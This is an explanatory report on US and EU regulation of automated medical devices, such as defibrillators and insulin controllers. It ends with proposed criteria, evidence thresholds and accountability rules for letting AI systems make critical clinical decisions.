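| Main question | Is this device safe and effective? | Is it equivalent to an earlier device, and does it meet the special controls? |
| Manufacturing methods | Part of the application | Generally not reviewed beforehand |
| Changes that need a submission | Any that affect safety or effectiveness | Those that could significantly affect them |

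Manufacturers on both routes must follow FDA's quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. The routes differ in whether FDA examines the manufacturing process before the device goes on sale. FDA argued that manufacturers had not been required to report many of the changes that led to AED recalls, and that earlier review might have prevented some of those recalls.

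Manufacturers and other commenters objected that requiring full approval would raise prices and make AEDs scarcer. They also blamed many failures on users who let batteries expire or skipped maintenance. Most malfunction reports came from self-tests, they said, and this showed that the self-tests worked. FDA replied that some failed self-tests reveal a defect that could leave the device unusable in an emergency. It conceded that it usually did not know how many devices were in use, so it could not calculate failure rates. FDA's case for tighter control is plausible, but the recall counts do not show how many failures full approval would prevent.

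A manual defibrillator, with which a clinician reads the rhythm and decides whether to shock, is in class II. Adding automatic analysis to the same hardware moves it to class III. One commenter proposed moving automated external defibrillators (AEDs) for professionals down to class II because trained staff are more likely to recognise a malfunction. The FDA refused, and said manufacturers should submit separate applications for professional and public models because their instructions and users differ.

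FDA gave manufacturers of existing AEDs 18 months to apply for premarket approval and let them keep selling the devices in the meantime. Philips had sold its HeartStart FR3 since 2011, and FDA approved it in May 2020 (FDA, *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator*, 2020).

### A lower class for insulin controllers

The first automated insulin systems were also in class III. *A new diabetes management option*, in Drug Discovery News, explains that each was a fixed combination of sensor, pump and software. FDA then created separate categories for the parts so that patients could combine products from different companies. MedTech Dive reports that FDA created the sensor category in March 2018, with Dexcom's G6, and the pump category in February 2019.

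Tandem requested a De Novo classification for its Control-IQ software in July 2019. FDA granted it five months later and put this type of controller in class II. FDA identified 12 risks and matched each with measures to reduce it. The special controls require, among other things:

- clinical data from the people who will use the controller, and a study showing that they can use it safely;
- tests showing that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when contact returns;
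- safe operation when incoming data fall outside the expected range;
- a record of commands, confirmations, alarms and malfunctions;
- a warning against use in children unless there is evidence that it is safe for them.

The controller may normally take readings only from a sensor in the category for integrated glucose monitors and send commands only to a pump in the matching category. These rules matter because a safe algorithm can still lead to a dangerous dose if it receives bad data or its pump misreads a command.

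Other companies have since used the shorter route. In February 2026, FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) cleared a Medtronic algorithm that responds to predicted low glucose. The software has no screen of its own, and users see its alerts through the pump or an app.

### Does the difference make sense?

The law lets FDA put even a life-supporting device in class II if the agency thinks it knows enough to write special controls that make the device reasonably safe. FDA decided that it could write such controls for insulin controllers but not for AEDs.

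The devices also fail differently, although FDA did not give this as its reason. A patient in fibrillation may have no other treatment available if an AED fails. After a faulty insulin dose, a patient may have time to eat sugar, check a blood glucose meter or inject by hand. But someone who is asleep has less chance to respond, and a large overdose can be fatal.

The manufacturing argument is harder to reconcile with the two routes. Glucose sensors and insulin pumps have been recalled for torn tubing, faulty wiring and a bad production line, much like the problems that persuaded FDA to tighten its control of AEDs. Special controls can require a manufacturer to test the connection between a pump and a controller, but they do not give FDA as much insight into how the factory operates. They also do not guarantee that tests find every software fault. The Control-IQ+ defect that miscalculated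 glucose trends around a lost sensor signal arose in a situation that the special controls require manufacturers to test.

There is still a good argument for class II. Trials had shown that automated insulin delivery improves glucose control, so slower approval would have delayed that benefit for patients. FDA expected the lower class to improve access. Its choice makes most sense if it uses the time saved on approval to monitor the devices closely once they are on sale.

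### What FDA asks of a closed-loop device

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices covers design and testing for all of these routes. It is not binding, and manufacturers can justify another approach. It applies only partly to pacemakers and other implants, which raise further questions about long-term use.

A hypothetical blood-pressure controller illustrates the recommendations. It measures pressure through a catheter in an artery and adjusts a noradrenaline infusion to reach a target of 75 mmHg.

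*Sensor faults.* If the catheter's tubing comes loose, the reading could fall to 10 while the true pressure is still 75. A controller that acts on this reading will give more noradrenaline and could raise the pressure dangerously. FDA asks manufacturers to plan for noise, missing data, delays and loss of calibration. A sensor accurate enough for a bedside monitor may not be accurate enough to control treatment. A manufacturer that uses a sensor already on sale should check that sensor's recalls and injury reports.

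A device may also measure a different quantity from the one it is meant to control. An automatic oxygen device for newborns, for example, uses pulse oximeter readings to control the oxygen in arterial blood. FDA asks the manufacturer to establish how well the two agree across the intended patients. Agreement can vary between patients because some oximeters read too high in people with darker skin. FDA added calibration drift and sensor failure to its list of risks after GE and Medtronic asked it to, according to *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023).

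*Limits on the controller.* The manufacturer can cap the rate of treatment, the total given and how fast the rate changes. The total should include treatment that the body has not yet responded to, such as insulin on board. Capping how fast the rate changes slows the effect of an error but does not correct it. If our controller can raise the infusion by at most 10% a minute, a false low reading could still increase it by 61% in five minutes.

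FDA also wants the device to alert staff when it has delivered the maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target. The patient might be bleeding, in which case more noradrenaline is the wrong treatment.

*Fallback mode.* A device that detects a fault it cannot resolve should enter a state that is safe until someone responds. In the FDA's example, a machine whose sensor is disconnected sounds an alert and continues the drug at a preset rate. Our controller could return to its average rate from before the reading fell rather than stop, because stopping noradrenaline abruptly could cause a collapse. The manufacturer should allow for the user's reaction time, so if a nurse may take ten minutes to arrive, the fallback has to be safe for at least that long.

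When automatic control stops, the nurse taking over needs to know why, how much drug the patient has received, how the vital signs have changed and how to fix the fault. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt staff to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Suppose a nurse gives two units of insulin by hand to a patient whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit. If that dose isn't entered, the controller will overestimate the patient's future glucose by 100 mg/dL and may give another two units.

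Two automatic devices can also work against each other. An anaesthetic lowers blood pressure, so a machine that deepens anaesthesia may cause our controller to give more noradrenaline. Each device might stay on target while the patient receives more and more of both drugs. The FDA asks manufacturers to study such interactions when they expect people to use control loops together.

Human-factors tests examine whether people can use the device safely. If the instructions rely on a user to notice a danger and intervene, the manufacturer should show that users actually do so. FDA accepts simulations but says that some errors caused by automation may appear only in real care. It recommends recording how users respond when a device enters fallback mode during a clinical study. It also suggests that trainees practise with failed alarms and experience their own complacency (monitoring less carefully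 because they trust the machine). The guidance sets no minimum success rate for users, which leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement.

*Animal and computational evidence.* FDA reserves animal studies for questions that analysis, bench tests and clinical studies cannot answer, and invites manufacturers to propose alternatives. Computer models can supplement or replace animal or clinical studies if the manufacturer shows that they are credible for that purpose. For a controller trained on data, the manufacturer should describe the model, how it divided the data between training and testing, and how well the patients in the data represent those who will use the device.

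The guidance gives no specific advice on designing clinical studies because closed-loop devices differ so much. Lenz (2022), commenting on the 2021 draft in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, noted that clinical testing did not appear to be a major focus. This is a gap, because a manufacturer could follow most of the guidance and still not know whether reaching its device's target helps patients. In large trials, closed-loop ventilation and automatic oxygen control have both held their targets well without clearly improving patient outcomes.

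### The engineering standard behind the guidance

The FDA repeatedly refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers. It covers instructions, usability, alarms, data records, fallback modes and the disturbances a controller must withstand. It also gives engineers common measures of how a controller responds.

Suppose a patient's pressure is 60 mmHg and our controller has to raise it to 75. The pressure peaks at 78, stays within 2 mmHg of the target from the sixth minute onwards, and averages 74 after that. Its performance is then:

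- *Relative overshoot:* 3 mmHg beyond the target after a planned rise of 15, or 20%.
- *Settling time:* six minutes, if the manufacturer has defined "settled" as within 2 mmHg.
- *Steady-state deviation:* 1 mmHg, the average error that remains.

The manufacturer specifies values for its device and tests whether the device meets them under normal and difficult conditions. The standard does not determine whether a 20% overshoot is safe, which depends on the drug and the patient. A brief overshoot of 3 mmHg is usually harmless, but a 20% overshoot after a planned rise of 50 mmHg would be 10 mmHg.

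### Updating a learned model within agreed limits

Retraining a model on new data may improve it, but FDA review of every retrained version would delay the improvements. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to agree on changes with FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Digital Health Center of Excellence* lists guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software.

A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan with the original device. The manufacturer then needs no further submission to release an update that follows the plan. Any other update is subject to the ordinary rules for changes.

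A hypothetical plan for an AED with a learned model lets the manufacturer retrain the model on new recordings from adults but not extend the device to children. Each new version must detect at least 95% of coarse fibrillation and withhold a shock for at least 99% of normal rhythms, on recordings that the developers did not use for training. If a version passes, the manufacturer first releases it to a few devices and checks the results. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

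The test can become less reliable each time the manufacturer repeats it. Suppose a retrained model with no real improvement has a 5% chance of looking better by luck. If the manufacturer independently tests 20 such models, the chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Fresh test recordings reduce this problem.

Small losses can also add up. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could reduce sensitivity by ten points. The plan should therefore compare every update with both the original and the previous version. These precautions matter more for a device that acts alone, because no clinician can catch a bad update's errors before they affect the patient.

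### Decision support that needs no review

Some medical software falls outside FDA's device rules altogether. Congress created an exemption for certain decision support in 2016, and FDA issued new guidance on it in January 2026. Software must meet four conditions to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
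- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

A program that reads a patient's record, suggests blood-pressure drugs and shows its reasons could qualify for this exemption. Software that diagnoses eye disease from a photograph is excluded because it analyses an image, and a closed-loop device is excluded because it acts on a signal without a professional's decision. Software that advises patients directly is also excluded. Utah's waiver of its own laws for prescription software does not change the federal test.

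The 2026 guidance is more permissive than FDA's 2022 version about software that gives a single recommendation. FDA had treated such software as a device, but it now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense, since adding a poor alternative to the screen would not help the doctor.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that a professional's ability to review a recommendation independently remains central to whether software needs FDA review. Software is not exempt if it supports decisions so urgent that the professional has no time to check its reasoning. But being able to check a recommendation does not ensure that a professional will catch its errors. In the experiment with CORA, physicians often gave up a right answer when a source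 seemed to support the model's wrong one. Software can therefore avoid FDA review because a doctor is supposed to check it, even if no one has measured how well doctors do so.

### A pilot before authorisation

Press reports in September 2026 described TEMPO, an FDA pilot that lets devices with generative AI reach patients before authorisation. FDA presents it as a pilot for digital health devices in general, not specifically for generative AI. According to the agency, manufacturers can ask it not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation while they collect and share real-world data. FDA runs TEMPO alongside ACCESS, a Medicare programme for treating chronic conditions with technology.

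Dexcom became the first participant in the FDA's digital device pilot in late July, and three more companies had joined by 21 August. One of them, Limbic, is developing an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

FDA restricts the TEMPO pilot to devices used with outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, FDA plans to choose up to ten US manufacturers in each of four areas of care and to accept only devices that pose no serious risk. Patients must give additional consent. Manufacturers therefore cannot use TEMPO to market a machine that makes critical decisions alone.

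The data may still be hard to interpret. People often seek treatment for depression when they feel worst, and many would improve without it. If 40% of a device's users improve, FDA will need a comparable group without the device to know how much of that improvement the software caused.

### Europe's single highest class

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices. National authorities designate these bodies, and no central agency approves devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four main classes: I, IIa, IIb and III.

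Rule 22 of the regulation puts a therapeutic device in class III, the highest European class, if its built-in diagnostic function "significantly determines the patient management by the device". It lists closed-loop systems and AEDs as examples. An automated insulin system that FDA would put in class II therefore belongs in class III in Europe. Pacemakers and ICDs are also in class III, under a separate rule for powered implants.

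Rule 22 comes closer than the US system to regulating automation itself. It classifies a device by whether it uses its own diagnosis to decide on treatment, whereas the US class depends on whether the regulator knows enough to write special controls. The rule is simple, but it treats a device that makes small, reversible adjustments like one that gives a shock. The high risk class has not kept full automation out of Europe, where an insulin system that needs no meal announcements received its CE marking in January 2026.

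The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for some of these devices. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body and the AI is the device itself or one of its safety components. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a conventional pacemaker, but it would cover a defibrillator with a learned rhythm classifier.

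Manufacturers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, log the systems' operation and design them for human oversight. They must also show that the systems are accurate, robust and secure. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Manufacturers can combine much of their work with the device assessment.

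The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028, a year after the original deadline. For uses that the Act lists separately, including triage of emergency patients, they apply from 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by its deadline generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

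The delay does not suspend the Medical Device Regulation, so a learned insulin controller still needs a class III assessment. The duties could change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements would not apply directly.

### Reports, recalls and studies after approval

In the US, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it recurred. The limit is five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm. Hospitals also have reporting duties, while patients and individual doctors can report voluntarily.

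European manufacturers usually have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone died or unexpectedly became seriously ill, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. For class III devices, they must also update a safety report at least once a year.

Modular insulin systems complicate this, because a patient with low glucose may have a sensor, a pump and a controller from different companies. Each company could assume that another will investigate. FDA therefore requires the controller's manufacturer to agree with the others beforehand on who will handle complaints and reports. The controller's log can help them find the fault. It can show that the pump confirmed a dose, but not that the insulin entered the patient.

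If a device is faulty, the manufacturer usually starts the recall, although FDA can order one. Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order to device classes, so class I means the most serious recalls but the lowest-risk devices. A class II insulin pump can therefore have a class I recall.

FDA can also require studies after a device goes on sale, either as a condition of premarket approval or by ordering them for certain class II and III devices. For insulin controllers, the special controls let FDA demand data on rare adverse events. The original Control-IQ trial shows why such data are needed. It followed 168 people for six months, or about 84 person-years, and recorded no severe hypoglycaemia. Even if everyone had used the controller, that result would be compatible with a rate as high as 3.6 cases per 100 person-years. Researchers would need to follow about 3,000 people for a year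 to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 person-years.

These regulatory systems are better at finding faults than at correcting outdated treatment. An ICD that shocks too early because a doctor chose old settings is working as designed, so the manufacturer may have nothing to recall.

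## Proposed criteria for letting an AI system make a critical decision

Most rules for automated devices are designed for machines with one job, such as pacing a heart or adjusting insulin, and are less useful for an AI system that can take a history, order a scan and start a drug. FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 sets out how the agency might judge such systems. Other proposals would license AI much as states license doctors, or let a system do more as evidence about it accumulates. None of this is policy yet, and FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

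### How independently it acts, and what a mistake would cost

FDA's paper classifies each function of a generative-AI device by its independence and by the harm from relying on a wrong output. In the two lower grades of independence, the software either only informs or directs an action. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives an example of each: a score for the risk of future heart disease, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. In the two higher grades, the software itself acts, either under a clinician's supervision or alone.

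Software that only gives information can still rank as risky. According to Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the risk grid, but advising someone whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to change a basal insulin dose, ranks high.

In the FDA's main example, software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. A needless course of antibiotics usually does little harm, although some patients are allergic. A clot-dissolving drug can limit brain damage if a clot caused the stroke, but it can kill if the cause was a bleed. It is dangerous even for suitable patients. Jonathan Emberson and colleagues (2014) pooled nine randomised trials of alteplase and found that 2.7% of treated patients had a fatal brain bleed within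 a week, compared with 0.4% of the others.

The paper's criteria depend on what software does, not how it is labeled, so an instruction still counts as one even if the software adds "talk to your doctor". A chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive, so FDA would assess whole conversations. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that FDA is considering harm from sending too many people to hospital as well as too few. FDA may also give a higher risk rating to software that takes measurements, because users often can't tell whether a measurement is wrong.

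The grid in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) has no axis for the harm caused by waiting. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) illustrates the problem, although the paper doesn't cover it because it does not use generative AI. The ICD's shock would fall in the highest-risk corner of the grid, since the device acts alone and a mistake can be severe. Yet the shock is one of the best-supported automated actions in medicine, because a one-minute delay to check the decision can do a patient in ventricular fibrillation far more harm than the check would prevent. *Regulating a Moving Target* compares the independence axis to the probability of harm in a standard engineering risk assessment, since less oversight lets more wrong outputs reach patients. But oversight stops those outputs only if the supervisor catches the errors and has time to act. The grid can therefore help FDA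 decide how much evidence to ask for, but it can't show whether a machine should act alone.

### An exam, then supervised practice

FDA is considering a test of competence in two parts, modelled on how doctors qualify. The first is benchmarking, in which developers run the device through large sets of test cases without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements that these tests could cover:

- *Safety:* recognising emergencies, staying within the permitted task, and admitting uncertainty.
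- *Clinical skill:* medical knowledge, asking for missing information, calculating doses, and communicating clearly.
- *Consistency:* giving stable answers when someone rephrases a question, and working equally well for different groups of patients.
- *Taking action:* planning several steps safely, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for a human before anything irreversible.

Developers would test the finished device, not just the underlying language model. FDA would require anyone or any language model grading the answers to be independent of both the device's maker and the underlying model's developer. Human graders would have to be experts.

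The second part is clinical confirmation. The options, from least to most rigorous, are a test on past patients' data, a shadow deployment, consultations with actors, expert review of real cases, and a prospective study. In a shadow deployment, the software runs in a working hospital but staff don't see its output. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

A shadow deployment could reveal, without hurting anyone, that stroke software would have ordered a clot-dissolving drug for someone with a brain bleed. It couldn't show whether patients recover better when the software gives the order, or how nurses respond to an order they doubt. For a treatment this dangerous, a randomised trial looks necessary before the software acts alone, though the FDA's discussion paper doesn't say so. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled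 Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA paper doesn't specify the level of evidence needed for each part of its grid or explain how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

For questions with no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". But an average error rate can hide the most serious errors. If a typical doctor makes ten mistakes in 1,000 cases, one of them life-threatening, and the device makes five, three of them life-threatening, the device is more accurate but also more dangerous. A comparison would have to count severe errors separately, and would need many more cases to measure them.

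Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, the tests manufacturers already do. She also sees a more basic gap, because pass marks should come from a statement of what the device must do, and the paper does not discuss how to write one for software whose output varies.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely once it is in use. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real cases, and checking for a gradual decline in performance.

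Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale examines only one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring continues as the software and the patients change. It adds that the cost of such a study can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. These points are reasonable, but Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory services to the companies that would benefit. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to allow it.

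How well review after sale can make up for less testing beforehand depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a device makes a dangerous error once in 500 uses, ten times as often as the tests before sale suggested. Clinics use it 10,000 times a month, and independent clinicians review a random 2% of cases. The device makes about 20 dangerous errors a month, but there is only a 33% chance that the 200 reviewed cases include one. After three months it has made about 60 such errors, and there is still a 30% chance that the reviewers have seen none.

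If the 60 errors are unsuitable antibiotics for sore throats, most of those patients will probably be fine. If they are clot-dissolving drugs for people with brain bleeds, many could die before anyone finds the fault. So the FDA has a good case for accepting more uncertainty about the strep software, but a poor case for accepting it about the stroke software. A hospital could review every stroke case at first to find the problem sooner, but that wouldn't help patients who had already been given the drug.

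### What the comments say

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, filed one of them on 19 October, the last day. It supports the two axes but wants objective rules for placing a device on them, with worked examples. It argues that without such rules, two companies could describe similar products differently, and a company might design its product to fall just below a boundary instead of making it safer.

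The Chamber also prefers tests of specific tasks to a general finding of "competency", which could suggest that software has a doctor's broad ability. This seems right for critical decisions. A high overall score would be weak evidence that a system can spot a brain bleed, and a system that only handles stroke orders doesn't need to be able to diagnose rashes.

The Chamber's argument about software for patients is weaker. It doesn't want FDA to treat such software as riskier by default, and asks the agency to consider safeguards, including any human who reviews the output before treatment. In experiments, many physicians have followed wrong advice from an AI, so a reviewer should count as a safeguard only if someone has measured how many errors reviewers catch.

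Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question whether FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the US, states license doctors and regulate the practice of medicine, while FDA regulates products. It is unclear which of them should regulate a system that examines a patient and prescribes a drug.

A decision could take a long time. Covington notes that FDA's main guidance on AI devices came years after its first discussion paper on them, published in 2019. Congress may act too. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a draft from Senator Bill Cassidy that would specify which AI products FDA oversees and let the agency review software changes on a rolling basis. He invited comments until 1 December.

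### Licensing AI like a clinician

FDA's idea of a competence test draws on proposals to treat clinical AI more like a doctor than a device. Innolitics reports that FDA's paper cites a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, published in *JAMA* in 2026, and an article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* the same year. The licensing model follows the stages of a medical career: training, a licence, supervised practice, periodic re-examination and public reporting of results. Supporters reason that examiners can't test open-ended software on every case it will meet, just as they can't for a doctor.

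The comparison is useful for deciding what to test and how often, but it breaks down in several places.

Exams work for doctors partly because human abilities are correlated. Someone who can manage a difficult case of heart failure can almost certainly read a drug label. AI systems can fail at an easy task after succeeding at a hard one, so their exam results are weaker evidence of how they would handle cases the exam left out.

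Every copy of an AI system has the same faults. If one doctor in 1,000 misunderstands a dosing rule, the mistake affects only that doctor's patients, but the same error in a system serving the patients of all 1,000 doctors affects all of them on the same day. The licensing standard for a widely used system should therefore be stricter than the standard for one doctor.

A doctor's knowledge changes slowly, whereas a company can replace a language model overnight, so an AI system's licence would have to apply to a particular version of the whole device. A licence also controls doctors partly because they fear losing it. With software, the threat would have to act on the company, and it would work only if a suspension cost the company enough to make it careful.

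### Widening autonomy in stages

Many proposals would start a system under close supervision and gradually loosen it, as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, describe three levels. At first the AI only watches for discrepancies and alerts staff. Next it makes recommendations, and a person reviews every one. After "convincing confirmation" that it is safe and stable, it may take some actions directly, but only in clearly defined uses and with continued supervision. They would also keep fixed rules at the centre of the system and use language models to check whether the rules' output fits the patient.

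Deciding what counts as convincing evidence is the hard part. Suppose a hospital will let software place orders by itself once the hospital is 95% confident that fewer than one order in 1,000 is harmful. It would need about 3,000 supervised cases without a single harmful order, which would take 30 weeks at 100 cases a week. If the supplier replaces the underlying model every six months, the hospital will never finish testing one version before the next arrives. It would have to keep using one version, or show by other means that results from the old version still apply to the new one.

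The pass mark should apply to what the software proposed before any doctor intervened, because those are the orders patients will receive at the next stage. The criteria should also include a rule for moving the software down a level after a serious error or a major update. Moving down will be difficult for companies and hospitals that have already cut their reviewing staff, so they need to plan for it before the software first moves up a level.

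### Eight conditions and four decisions

These proposals and experience with older devices point to eight conditions for letting a machine make a critical decision alone. There should be little time for a human check. The task should be narrow, with a goal that people can measure and agree on. The machine needs reliable information about the patient and a safe fallback for when it can't decide, and its error rates should have been measured in realistic tests. Someone must be responsible if something goes wrong, and the patient should have consented.

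Lack of time differs from the other seven criteria because it is the reason to automate a decision at all. If a doctor can check a decision without harmful delay, as with Utah's prescription renewals, the main remaining reasons to remove the doctor are cost and a shortage of staff.

The table applies the conditions to an ICD shock, an automated insulin dose at night, an order for a clot-dissolving drug in stroke, and the withdrawal of life support. The first two exist, while the last two are hypothetical uses of AI.

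| Condition | ICD shock | Overnight insulin | Stroke treatment order | Withdrawal of life support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little time for a check | Yes, seconds | Yes, a dose every five minutes while the user sleeps | Partly, minutes matter but a doctor is often present | No, usually days |
| Narrow task | Yes | Yes | Partly, it combines a scan, the time of onset and the patient's history | No |
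| Measurable, agreed goal | Yes, end the rhythm | Yes, glucose in range | Mostly, less disability at some risk of bleeding | No, it depends on the patient's values |
| Reliable information | Usually, but leads can break | Usually, but sensors can misread | Partly, the time of onset may be a relative's guess | No |
| Tested error rates | Yes | Yes for common errors, less so for rare ones | Not for the whole decision | Very hard to test |
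| Safe fallback | Partly, holding back can kill | Partly, preset basal insulin | Yes, if a stroke doctor is available | Yes, continue treatment |
| Responsible party | Manufacturer for faults, physician for settings | Manufacturers, clinician and user share it | Unsettled | Doctors, with the patient or family |
| Consent | Before the implant | When starting the device | Often impossible at the time | Essential, through earlier wishes or someone who speaks for the patient |

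The ICD and the insulin system meet most of the conditions, and the ones they don't fully meet correspond to their known failures, such as broken leads and sensors that misread. Neither has a perfect fallback. If a device only partly meets a condition, that is therefore a reason to look for a remedy rather than to reject the device automatically.

Speed matters in stroke treatment. In Emberson's analysis, treatment within three hours raised the share of patients with little or no disability by about 10 percentage points, and treatment between three and four and a half hours raised it by about 5. If the two groups' average times to treatment differed by about 100 minutes, each minute of delay reduced this benefit by about 0.05 percentage points.

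Suppose 1% of the software's orders go to patients with a brain bleed, each such order does 50 points of harm, and a doctor would catch half of them. The doctor's check then prevents 0.01 × 50 × 0.5, or 0.25 points of harm per order on average, which justifies a delay of up to about five minutes. If only 0.1% of the orders were that dangerous, the limit would be about 30 seconds. These figures are rough, but they show that the answer depends on how often the software makes this error, which someone would have to measure.

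A hospital can also avoid most of the delay by having the software alert the stroke team and start the preparations while a doctor looks at the scan. This gives the patient nearly all the benefit of automation while keeping the doctor's check. A remote clinic with no stroke doctor has a stronger case for letting the software decide, but it has nobody to take over when the software is unsure, and it may not be able to treat a bleed.

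A machine should not decide alone to withdraw life support, however accurate it becomes. The decision is rarely urgent, and people disagree about the goal. One patient might accept severe disability to stay alive, while another with the same scan would not.

The data are also misleading. Suppose software predicts death for 100 patients. Doctors withdraw treatment from 90 of them, who all die, and continue treating the other ten, of whom eight die. The prediction appears to be 98% accurate, but it was right for only 80% of the patients whose treatment continued, and nobody can know how many of the 90 would have lived with treatment. A model trained on such records may count deaths caused by withdrawing treatment as evidence that withdrawing it was correct. Software could still help a family by estimating the chance of recovery, if doctors explain this weakness.

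### Does waiting for proof cost lives?

Demanding proof can harm patients by delaying treatments that work. In the AVID trial, one fewer patient died within a year for every 14 who received an ICD instead of a drug, so many patients would have died if ICDs had been delayed for long. Supporters of medical AI can make the same argument, especially where the alternative is no care at all. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. In an early study, the software ranked a person with tuberculosis above a person without it 84% of the time. That may be worse than an expert, but many patients have no expert to read their X-ray.

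But doctors don't know in advance which innovations will save lives. Many hospitals adopted tight glucose control after one promising trial, and a larger trial later found about one extra death for every 38 patients treated this way. In that case, waiting for better evidence would have saved lives.

A hospital system can often test a machine while introducing it. Suppose 20,000 patients a year could receive a new treatment system, which has a 70% chance of saving one life per 100 patients and a 30% chance of causing one extra death per 100. If every hospital adopts it now, the expected gain is 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 200 = 80 lives a year. If a random half of the patients receive it for one year, the expected gain that year is only 40. If the trial gives the right answer, hospitals keep the system only if it works, and the expected gain rises to 140 lives a year. Compared with immediate adoption,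 the trial is expected to save 40 fewer lives in the first year and 60 more in each later year.

The comparison assumes that nobody would discover the harm without a trial. This is plausible because one extra death per 100 very sick patients is easy to miss, and a review of the machine's outputs might not reveal it. A real trial might take longer or give the wrong answer. Randomising is also hard to defend when the alternative is certain death, which is why nobody withholds a shock from patients in fibrillation to see whether shocks work. The benefit of most proposed uses of AI is much less certain.

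### Who is accountable?

The second objection is that accuracy doesn't determine who should answer for a mistake. Even if a system is right 99.9% of the time, patients in the other 0.1% of cases still need an explanation, treatment and perhaps compensation. Brown and Yamoah argue that accountability usually follows the person who made the decision. A clinician who reviews and endorses an AI's output is responsible for it, but if nobody reviews the output, it becomes unclear who is responsible.

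The objection is correct, but it doesn't mean a person must approve every action. Nobody approves each shock an ICD delivers, and responsibility can still be divided in advance. The manufacturer should answer for the error if stroke software misreads a scan, the hospital if a nurse enters the wrong time of onset, and the doctor who set the treatment criteria if they were too broad. The FDA's paper takes a similar approach to devices that use another company's language model. The model's developer could send the agency confidential information about it, but according to Hall Render, the device's maker would remain responsible for showing that the finished product is safe and effective.

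An injured patient can't easily work out which part failed, so it would be better for one party, probably the manufacturer or the hospital, to compensate the patient and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The device would need to keep a record detailed enough to show what happened.

Current US law does not reliably give patients a legal remedy when a device harms them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA's premarket approval of a device blocks most claims under state law that its design or labelling was unsafe. A federal judge relied on that ruling in 2009 to dismiss lawsuits over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis defibrillator lead, although the company later agreed to a settlement. The ruling does not generally block claims over devices that FDA clears through the 510(k) route. Passing a safety review therefore does not make a manufacturer answerable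 for harm, and patients can have fewer legal remedies when a device has passed the stricter review.

Digital Health Insights considers it unclear how FDA's proposed "median clinician" standard for devices would fit with liability for harm. Courts judge doctors partly by what a reasonable colleague would have done, but a device could match the median clinician on average and still make a mistake that no reasonable clinician would make.

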